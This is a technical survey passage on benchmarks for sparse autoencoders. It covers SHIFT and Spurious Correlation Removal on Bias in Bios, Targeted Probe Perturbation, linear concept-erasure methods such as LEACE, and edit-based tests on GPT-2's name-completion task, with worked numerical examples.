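RAVEL tests separation by editing facts that a language model recalls. Latents that separate concepts should also help repair a classifier that relies on a spurious correlation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) attempted such a repair in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Karvonen and colleagues then turned SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs, called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR).

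### Male professors and female nurses

The data come from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender. According to *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023), the dataset's creators inferred gender automatically from a list of pronouns and names. They wanted to show that gender can affect even a simple prediction of a person's profession, which is a risk in automated hiring.

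Marks and colleagues drew two sets from this collection. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly and nothing in the labels shows that profession is the intended concept. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers trained one linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M and another on activations from Gemma-2-2B, in both cases using only the ambiguous set. They then took four steps:

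1. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent affected the classifier's output, and kept the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, from SAEs at many points in each model.
2. They read the texts on which each latent fired most strongly and the words it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They rejected 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
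3. They set the rejected latents to zero.
4. They retrained the classifier on the ambiguous set, with those latents still at zero. This step is optional.

The balanced set played no part in these steps. It served to measure the result and to build some of the comparison methods.

### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracies on the balanced set, in percent. Gender accuracy treats the answer "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female", so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

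| Method | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents zeroed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
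| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Two simpler quantities lie behind these figures. Let $m$ be the classifier's profession accuracy on biographies that match the training pattern (male professors and female nurses), and let $c$ be its profession accuracy on those that conflict with it. On a matching biography, the answer is right for both concepts or wrong for both. On a conflicting one, it is right for exactly one. So

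$$\text{profession} = \frac{m + c}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{m + (1 - c)}{2}$$

Solving for the original Pythia classifier gives $m = 0.99$ and $c = 0.25$. The classifier was almost always right when gender and profession agreed, but it followed gender three times out of four when they did not. After SHIFT, $m$ is 0.93 and $c$ is 0.85, so SHIFT removed most of the reliance on gender, with a modest drop in accuracy when gender and profession agreed.

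Gemma's result before retraining is more mixed. Its gender accuracy fell to nearly 50%, but $m$ dropped from almost 1 to 0.78, so the classifier made mistakes on biographies that it had previously classified correctly. Either the 43 latents also carried information about profession, or the classifier's weights no longer suited the altered activations.

Zeroing random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents matters. Choosing latents by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions, which requires gender labels. The same label-based selection worked poorly on neurons because, according to Marks and colleagues, the neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. This is evidence that latents separate the two concepts better than neurons do, but the comparison allowed only 55 neurons, to match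 the number of latents, and that may have been too few. In the same paper's experiments on grammar, about 100 units from the SAEs explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons.

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are an activation's similarities to a list of concept vectors. On Gemma, it clearly outperformed SHIFT before SHIFT's fourth step, which retrains the classifier. SHIFT performed better only after that step.

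### What retraining adds

Retraining raised Gemma's profession accuracy from 76.0% to 95.0%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced set. A linear classifier cannot restore information that an edit destroyed, so nearly all of the useful information about profession must have survived the removal of the 43 latents. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a mismatch between the classifier's old weights and the edited activations, and the latents were better isolated than they first appeared.

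Retraining also tests more strictly whether gender was completely removed than rechecking the original classifier does. Gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set, so a new classifier could relearn it from any remaining traces. Gender accuracy after retraining was only 52.0% for Pythia and 52.4% for Gemma, so the new classifiers relearned little. Some traces of gender may still have remained, since profession predicts the labels just as well and the new classifiers may have relied on it because it had become easier to detect than gender.

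### Deleting the words instead

A much simpler method, which uses no SAE, works about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations after the first layer. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, but the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on the unbiased test data, with 89.2% for the worst group. When the classifier used activations from layer 4, as Marks and colleagues had, the same deletion gave only 86.5%.

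The critique also examined which latents contributed most to SHIFT's results. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia came from the embedding layer, where a token's vector does not depend on its context, so latents there can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she". Zeroing those ten alone gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

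SHIFT may therefore have succeeded largely by deleting gendered words indirectly. One of its authors accepts this in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, and worries that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which it succeeds and word deletion fails. The 45 latents in later layers remove much of the bias without those in the embedding layer, which is some evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words, but a latent in a later layer can still respond mainly to pronouns.

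Word deletion requires the researcher to already know that gender is the problem, whereas a person who inspects the latents in SHIFT might discover a correlation that nobody had suspected. The professor and nurse experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had built the correlation into the data.

### Automating the procedure

A person can't read dozens of latents for each of several hundred SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure. SCR starts with the same kind of data. A biased set contains, for example, only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set contains all four combinations of gender and profession. The researchers train a linear probe on the biased set, choose $k$ latents for the spurious concept, set them to zero, and measure how accurately the unchanged probe predicts the intended concept on the balanced set.

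The latents were chosen in two ways, both based on attribution scores. The first follows SHIFT. It takes the latents that matter most to the biased probe, then uses a language model to identify which of them are irrelevant to the intended concept. The second trains another probe to predict the spurious concept and takes the latents that matter most to that probe, so it doesn't need a language model to judge relevance.

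The score expresses the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the edit, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose the biased probe gets 62% of professions right on the balanced set, the edit raises this to 82%, and the oracle gets 94%:

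$$S = \frac{0.82 - 0.62}{0.94 - 0.62} = \frac{0.20}{0.32} = 0.625$$

The edit has closed five-eighths of the gap. An edit that changes nothing scores 0, and one that damages the intended concept more than it helps scores below 0. This baseline is easier to interpret than that of RAVEL's Disentangle score, where an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5.

Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable across pairs of classes, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. A chance fluctuation of two percentage points moves the score by 0.06 if the gap is 32 points and by 0.25 if the gap is 8 points.

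The score of 0.625 can also come from two quite different edits. A base accuracy of 62% could mean an accuracy of $m = 0.99$ on matching biographies and $c = 0.25$ on conflicting ones, as it did for Pythia in the SHIFT experiment.

| | Matching ($m$) | Conflicting ($c$) | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Edit A | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
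| Edit B | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Edit A removes the probe's reliance on gender entirely but makes it worse at recognising professions, so it fails on isolation. Edit B leaves profession recognition intact but also leaves much of the reliance on gender, so it fails on completeness. Their SCR scores are identical, but gender accuracy, which Marks and colleagues reported alongside profession accuracy, distinguishes them.

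### A language model as the judge

In the version with a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human. For each latent, it received the five texts that activated the latent most among 10,000 samples of web text, the tokens the latent promoted, and four worked examples. It then rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. A latent gets a 1 even if just a few single tokens are distantly related to the concept. The judge still tended to give related latents a 0, so the researchers counted any latent rated 1 or higher as related.

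The researchers checked the judge by labelling 60 examples by hand, and revised the prompt where its ratings differed from theirs. After the revisions, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. These values met the researchers' minimum standard, but if chance alone would produce agreement on half of the latents, the judge still disagreed with them on 28% of latents for gender and 21% for profession. If they measured agreement on the same 60 examples they used to revise the prompt, agreement on new latents would probably be lower.

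The judge's mistakes matter less than they might, because scores with and without its filter correlated at 0.81. The judge found most latents chosen by the gender probe interpretable, especially for SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. The researchers concluded that the version without a judge is a good substitute, and it takes only seconds once the activations have been computed. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

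Without a judge, SCR no longer tests whether anyone could understand the latents. It also needs a label for the spurious concept on every input used to train the second probe, whereas a person using SHIFT needs no gender labels and only has to recognise that a latent concerns gender. This version of SCR corresponds to the comparison method that used gender labels to choose latents in the SHIFT experiment.

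### The class pairs and what the probes learn

To make the results less dependent on professors and nurses, Karvonen and colleagues average the score over several pairs of classes. SAEBench uses eight:

| Data | Pairs of classes | Other concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | professor/nurse, architect/journalist, surgeon/psychologist, attorney/teacher | gender |
| Amazon Reviews | software/electronics, books/music on CD and vinyl, toys and games/industrial and scientific goods, office products/pet supplies | sentiment |

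Amazon Reviews contains customer reviews with star ratings that show whether each review is positive or negative. A biased set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. These pairs are probably a harder test than the biographies, because no short list of words indicates a review's sentiment the way pronouns indicate gender.

The biased probe has to learn something about both concepts, or removing one won't improve its accuracy on the other much. Adding the formulas for the two accuracies gives $m + 0.5$, so they can't sum to more than 1.5, and their average can't exceed 75%. A probe that reads only profession already scores close to 100% on profession, which leaves little room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose pairs for which the probe reached at least 60% on both concepts. The balance also depends on training settings. With large batches,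 the probe on Gemma-2-2B learned so little about gender that its gender accuracy was below 55%, while smaller batches gave a more even mixture.

The concept a probe favours also depends on the model. Probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers had to reverse the experiment and remove profession to improve the prediction of gender. The table gives accuracies on the balanced set before the edit and after the most successful edit with any SAE.

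| Model and classes | Concept removed | Gender, before | Gender, after | Profession, before | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | gender | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | gender | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | profession | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | profession | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

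The edits on Pythia removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. The best edit for Gemma's professors and nurses barely reduced gender accuracy, but it left profession accuracy at 0.65, well above the 0.50 that complete removal would give. This edit resembles edit B in the earlier example. "Spurious" here means whichever concept the experimenter chooses to remove. A high score on Gemma does not necessarily mean that an SAE has cleanly separated out gender.

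### Which SAEs score well

On Gemma-2-2B, with 50 latents and the judge, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored standard ReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold. Both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored highest at an L0 between 20 and 100. On average, the SAEs reached 85% of their final score within the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens. This fast rise makes SCR convenient for monitoring training, but it may also mean that the test depends on common, easily learned latents, such as those for pronouns.

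Better SAEs can make up for using fewer of them. In the original setting, where a classifier on Pythia-70M distinguishes professors from nurses, standard SAEs at the embedding and at several points in each of the next five layers raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. A single TopK SAE on one layer raised it to 90%.

SAEBench extended the comparison to seven types of SAE, zeroing 20 latents in its main results. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest and ReLU SAEs lowest. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents so that a small group learns broad concepts and larger groups add detail. Karvonen and colleagues say spurious correlation removal (SCR) is one of the metrics that distinguish the designs most clearly, with margins of 30% to 40% for the hierarchical ones. For most of the other types, the score falls as the SAE gets wider. Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on Pythia-160M. The researchers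 suspect that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well.

An SAE can do better than other SAEs without separating the concepts well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit, ran SCR five times on a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and reported an average score of only 0.16 with 20 latents zeroed and 0.24 with 500.

### A probe is not the model

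A high score shows that a small set of latents carries much of what one probe uses to detect the spurious concept, and that zeroing them leaves enough of the intended concept for the probe to work. Neither SCR nor SHIFT tests whether the edit changes the language model's output, such as what it writes about a female professor. In SCR, the probe is applied directly to the edited activation, and the model's later layers do not run. SHIFT edits latents at earlier points in the model, so their effects pass through some of its layers, but the final measurement is still a classifier's accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that associations in activations poorly predict how an edit affects the output, which is a reason not to assume that the model would write differently.

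*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) comes closer to testing the model itself, since it also measures how much removing a concept harms text prediction. In its experiments, SAEs allowed more selective removal than the model's own neurons did. The paper also tests an alternative to zeroing, which estimates how characteristic each activation value is of the target concept and suppresses the activation only to that extent. In a check on a second model, this method did the least harm to text prediction on all but one of the data sets. Zeroing a latent may therefore understate how well an SAE can separate two concepts if the latent responds to them at different strengths.

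### Methods built for erasing concepts

Other researchers have worked on removing gender from activations without an SAE, often also using Bias in Bios. One early method, INLP, trains a linear classifier for gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) instead searched for the best direction to remove, and found in every experiment that removing one was enough to make linear classifiers fail, whereas INLP needed to remove several.

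*LEACE* (2023) replaced the search with a formula. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, the edited activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary around it. Reading from the right, the formula centres the activation, rescales it so that the variation is equal in all directions, picks out the part along one direction (the job of $P$), scales that part back, and subtracts it. Afterwards the average activation is the same for men and women, and no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. Among edits of this linear kind, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that achieves this.

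*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applied LEACE to all 28 professions without retraining, and profession accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 81.1%. However, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession narrowed only from 14.2 to 12.1 points. LEACE's erasure guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that gender could still be predicted with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE was applied to Bias in Bios. Zeroing SAE latents does not guarantee erasure even against linear classifiers.

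LEACE could not have solved the problem that Marks and colleagues set themselves. In the ambiguous set, "male" and "professor" label exactly the same biographies, so equalising the averages for men and women would also equalise them for professors and nurses, and no linear classifier could then separate the professions. Unlike LEACE, SHIFT does not need data in which the two labels differ. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* says that if researchers could collect data isolating gender, SHIFT would "most certainly not beat" methods that use such data.

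SCR trains a probe on gender labels, so dedicated erasure methods are direct competitors to SAEs on this task. Karvonen and colleagues say that they used the task to compare SAEs, not to improve on those methods. A LEACE score on the same class pairs would be a natural skyline for SCR, as DAS is for RAVEL, because it would show how much of the gap a single well-chosen direction can close.

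## Testing whether different concepts use different latents

SCR needs texts with two labels each, such as profession and gender, and pairs of classes for which a probe learns something about both labels. Few datasets meet these conditions, so in the paper that introduced SCR, Karvonen and colleagues also proposed Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which needs only one label per text and works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. TPP zeroes the latents for one class and checks whether the probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes stay accurate.

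### One probe and one latent set per class

SAEBench runs TPP on two datasets with five classes each. From Bias in Bios it takes accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. From Amazon Reviews it takes toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific goods, musical instruments, and electronics. For each dataset, the test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each class to distinguish its texts from a random mix of texts from the other classes. SAEBench uses 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.
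2. For each class, rank the latents by their signed attribution scores for that class's probe, and take the top $k$ as the latent set.
3. Set one class's latents to zero and measure the accuracy of all five probes again, without retraining them.
4. Restore those latents and repeat the third step for each of the other classes.

Five latent sets and five probes give a matrix of 25 accuracies. The test takes about two minutes per SAE, compared with 45 for RAVEL, because the language model doesn't have to run again once its activations are stored.

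### The score and its sign

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any edit, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ are set to zero. The drop in accuracy is

$$D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$$

With $m$ classes, the score is the average drop in the targeted probes minus the average drop in the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} D_{i,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}$$

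Suppose there are three classes and each class's probe initially scores 0.95. Zeroing any one class's latents lowers that class's probe score to 0.70 and the other two scores to 0.93.

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accountant | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dentist | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Filmmaker | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

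The targeted probes lose 0.25 and the others lose 0.02, so the score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

Both papers print the formula with the subtraction reversed, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would make this good result −0.23. SAEBench's results have the opposite sign. One of its output files, *Upload tpp/gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc_blocks.24* on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists an intended drop of 0.325, an unintended drop of 0.107 and a total of 0.218 for sets of 20 latents. Higher scores are therefore better in practice, and the formula above follows that convention.

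The formula printed in the 2024 paper takes the maximum over the cells of the matrix, while SAEBench takes their average. A single pair of classes could therefore decide much of the 2024 paper's score, and the sizes of the scores in the two papers may not be comparable.

An edit scores 0 if it changes nothing or damages all the probes equally. The highest possible score is well below 1, because a probe that has lost all its evidence and always predicts "no" is still right half of the time if half of its test texts belong to its class. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can then lose only about 0.45, so a score of 0.23 is about half the maximum.

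### Three meanings of "non-overlapping"

According to Karvonen and colleagues, a high score indicates that "concepts are captured by distinct sets of latents". That could mean any of three things:

- **No shared latents.** The list of latents for dentists and the list for accountants have no entry in common.
- **No aligned directions.** The directions that the two sets add to the activation are close to perpendicular.
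- **No spillover.** Zeroing the latents for dentists leaves the accountant probe as accurate as before.

TPP measures only spillover. It doesn't compare the lists of latents or their directions, and two sets that look distinct in both comparisons can still affect each other's probes.

In an invented example, latent A fires strongly on biographies of dentists and weakly on those of accountants, perhaps because both often run a private practice. Latent B does the reverse. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The dentist probe subtracts B's value from A's and classifies the biography as a dentist's if the result is above 0.5.

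| Biography | Latent A | Latent B | Probe's sum | Sum with A zeroed | Sum with B zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Accountant | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Filmmaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution score selects A for dentists and, with a mirror-image probe, B for accountants. Zeroing A makes the dentist probe miss every dentist, as intended. But zeroing B makes the same probe classify every accountant as a dentist, because B no longer cancels A's weak activity on accountants. The two sets share no latents and their directions do not overlap, yet each probe depends on the other's set. If A fired only on dentists and B only on accountants, zeroing B would leave the dentist probe's classifications unchanged.

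Conversely, two sets of 20 latents could share one that contributes almost nothing to either probe, and the score would hardly change. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of spillover, because zeroing one set can lower another probe's sum on every text without changing the score, as long as no text crosses the threshold.

TPP also can't detect some kinds of mixing because its classes are mutually exclusive. Each biography has one profession, so TPP doesn't test whether latents separate two concepts that occur together in the same text. Suppose a latent fires only on female dentists and its direction carries both the profession and the gender. Zeroing it lowers the dentist probe's accuracy and leaves the filmmaker probe's unchanged. TPP counts this as a success because no probe measures whether the edit also removed gender. SCR does test this harder kind of separation, but it works with fewer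 datasets.

### Incomplete sets and spillover

A low score has two possible causes. The latent set may be incomplete, so that the targeted probe barely changes, or the edit may spill over and harm the other probes too. The average drops show which cause dominates, and the full matrix shows which classes are responsible. In this invented case, every probe again starts at 0.95:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
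|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Attorney | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Dentist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The targeted probes lose 0.25 on average, as in the first example, and the others lose 0.10, so the score is 0.15. The matrix shows two problems. The accountant and attorney sets each damage the other profession's probe almost as much as their own, while the dentist set harms no other probe but misses most of what the dentist probe uses. Adding latents might fix the dentist set but probably wouldn't help the other two.

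If accuracy drops in a probe's column whichever set of latents is zeroed, the probe may be fragile, and the latents may be less mixed than the score suggests.

Both failures appear in the Hugging Face file, which covers a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. "Own" is the average drop in the targeted probes, and "others" is the average drop in the other probes.

| Latents zeroed per class | Professions, own | Professions, others | Professions, score | Products, own | Products, others | Products, score |
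|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Products with 5 latents (0.07) and professions with 500 (0.09) have similar scores, but for different reasons. The 5 latents hold too little information about a product category for their removal to affect its probe much. Removing 500 latents ruins the probe for the targeted profession, but it also nearly ruins the probes for the other four.

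The spillover between professions is too large to come only from errors like those in the example, where zeroing the accountant latent caused errors only on accountants. If half of a probe's test texts come from its own class and the rest are split evenly among the other four, accountants make up an eighth of the dentist probe's test texts. Getting all of them wrong would lower its accuracy by 0.125. The actual drop averages 0.19 with 20 latents, so zeroing one profession's set must also change the answers on biographies from other professions.

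The file also lists the drops for each class. With 20 latents, the set for cell phones lowered its own probe by 0.32, while the set for industrial and scientific goods lowered its own by only 0.09. Both lowered the other probes by an average of 0.02. The file gives class numbers instead of names, and this reading assumes that they follow the order of the published list. The industrial set is therefore incomplete, which is unsurprising for a category that covers so many kinds of product. The file averages each set's side effects over the other four probes, so it can't show which pairs of classes are entangled.

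### The effect of set size

For professions, this SAE scores best with about 10 latents per class, at 0.27. For products, the score keeps rising up to 100 latents and then levels off. Averaging the two datasets hides this difference. Between 20 and 500 latents, the score for professions falls by almost two-thirds and the score for products nearly doubles, but the overall score only moves from 0.22 to 0.23.

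SAEBench's main setting of 20 latents is still reasonable for ranking SAEs, since the ranking is stable from 5 to 50 latents. But a low score at 20 may mean only that the classes are broad.

### Which SAEs score well

In the 2024 experiments, Karvonen and colleagues zeroed up to 50 latents on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored standard ReLU SAEs. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest and ReLU SAEs lowest, as on SCR. The Matryoshka advantage held in the usual L0 range of 20 to 200 and was most visible in the versions with 65,000 latents. (Outside that range, TPP tends to favour SAEs with many more active latents.)

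Scores also fell in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google, as the number of latents rose from 16,000 to a million. Part of the decline may come from incomplete sets, since a fixed number of latents covers less of a class if a larger SAE splits the class among more latents.

TopK SAEs had reached 80% of their final score after 10% of their 200 million training tokens, and standard SAEs after 31%. The researchers saved no checkpoints between those two points, so the real difference in speed could be smaller. On average, scores rose throughout training.

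As with SCR, a second version used a language model as judge, in this case to keep only latents related to the class. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.88, slightly higher than for SCR, so leaving out the judge changes the comparison between SAEs very little. One exception was an untrained standard SAE, which scored relatively well on Gemma-2-2B without the judge. Its latents were random, and about 9,000 were active at a time, although the activation has only 2,304 entries. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high score to this density, and the two versions began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser.

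The exception shows that TPP requires little of individual latents. Among thousands of random directions, some can happen to matter more to one probe than to the others. Ranking by attribution score can pick these out, and zeroing them produces the selective damage that the test rewards. A good score is thus evidence of separate effects on a few probes. It is also reasonable evidence that a person could recognise the concepts in the latents, but only if the SAE is sparse. Small differences between trained SAEs also deserve caution, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found TPP too noisy at small set sizes to compare SAEs from a single run.

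## Language tests in which the experimenter controls the concepts

SCR and TPP use biographies and reviews that people wrote for other purposes. Each text has one or two labels, and the researcher has little control over which concepts occur together. In chess and Othello, by contrast, a program can compute every fact about a position. Three studies gain some of that control in language and image models by constructing the inputs: sentences with two interchangeable names, sentences from a small grammar, and photographs edited to change one attribute.

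### A sentence with two names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and GPT-2 small gives the right name about 91% of the time. Three attributes matter in such a prompt: the single name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

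Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) involved in this task. Some of these heads detect the repeated name and produce a signal that keeps later heads, called name movers, from attending to it. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore knew roughly which attributes should matter at each point in the model.

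They used the labels to build a reference dictionary. The direction for an attribute value $v$ is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}$$

An activation for the example prompt is then approximately $\bar{x}$ plus three directions, one each for Mary, John and the order of the names. To replace Mary with Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. They compared the model's next word after each edit with its next word when they swapped in the activation from a prompt that contained the new value. The two words matched more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the model they tested.

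Simple averages work here because the names and their order vary independently. In a dataset of only male professors and female nurses, averaging would give gender and profession the same direction. When attributes are partly correlated, Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression that fits all the directions together.

This supervised dictionary serves as an upper reference point for SAE performance, as DAS does on RAVEL. It shows that the activations contain a usable direction for each attribute value, and that an edit only needs to remove one direction and add another.

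### Scoring an edit by its size

For the SAEs, the researchers did not choose a fixed latent set for each attribute. They took the activation $x$ from the original prompt and the activation $x'$ from a prompt that differs only in the attribute to be changed. They then looked for a few latents to remove from $x$ and a few to add from $x'$ so that the result came as close as possible to $x'$:

$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\| x - \sum_{i \in R} h_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} h_i' d_i - x' \Big\| \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ latents in } R \text{ and } A \text{ together}$$

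Here $R$ contains latents active on the original prompt and $A$ contains latents active on the other prompt, $x'$. Checking every combination would take too long, so a greedy search built the edit step by step. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with $x'$.

This test needs the limit on $k$ because the two prompts share every attribute except the one being edited. Without the limit, replacing the whole activation would be a perfect edit and would not test the SAE. In RAVEL, by contrast, replacing the whole activation of Paris with that of Tokyo damages the other attributes, because the two cities differ in all of them.

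The number of latents is not enough on its own, because one latent can account for most of an activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the reconstruction that each latent contributes:

$$w_i = \frac{(h_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{x} - b_D)}{\|\hat{x} - b_D\|^2}$$

These weights add up to 1. If three latents have perpendicular directions and values of 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. Removing only the first latent discards 64% of the reconstruction.

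The test is lenient in that the search can pick different latents for each prompt. An SAE with a joint latent for "Mary, in first place" can pass by swapping it for the joint latent for "Anna, in first place". The same kind of edit worked on the red and round objects only if the researcher knew each object's shape. Success therefore shows that a small edit exists for each prompt, but not that the SAE has separate latents for the attributes.

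Even so, the SAEs did much worse than the reference dictionary. Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on activations from the task prompts and another on ordinary web text. Changing up to six latents in the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name. The most successful of these edits removed more weight than the supervised edits did. The results for the repeated name are mostly unclear, because in many places the model's prediction was nearly always the same with or without the edit. The SAE edits failed in the name movers, where a difference could be measured.

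Edits to the SAEs trained on web text often had no noticeable effect until they changed 32 or more latents, and some of these edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction. For comparison, the researchers trained SAEs on the task prompts with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. On this task, these SAEs did far worse than SAEs trained normally on the same prompts, and about as well as the ones trained on web text. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might have scored higher.

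In this study, the latents that best detected an attribute were also fairly good choices for editing it. For the task-trained SAEs, editing only the latents with the highest F1 scores for the attribute worked almost as well as the unrestricted search.

### Hidden names and scattered order

The reference dictionary also helped explain some of the failures. In one name mover head, the activation that controls what the head attends to contains both names. Removing either name changes the gap between the model's scores for the two names by about 0.5, compared with an average gap of 3.3. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found latents for many single names but few repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion.

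They noticed that the directions for single names were slightly longer, and tested whether this was the cause. As they subtracted a growing fraction of the single-name directions from the activations, SAEs found more latents for repeated names. A concept can therefore be present in the activations and affect the output, yet get no latents of its own because a slightly stronger concept shares the activation.

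The order of the names had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs often used ten or more latents for it. Each fired on a small group of prompts with no recognizable theme, and the groups barely overlapped. Similar latents appeared more often than expected by chance when the random seed or training data changed, so overfitting does not fully explain them. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with enough latents can reach a lower training loss by splitting the clusters than by using one latent for each.

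### Sentences with adjustable correlations

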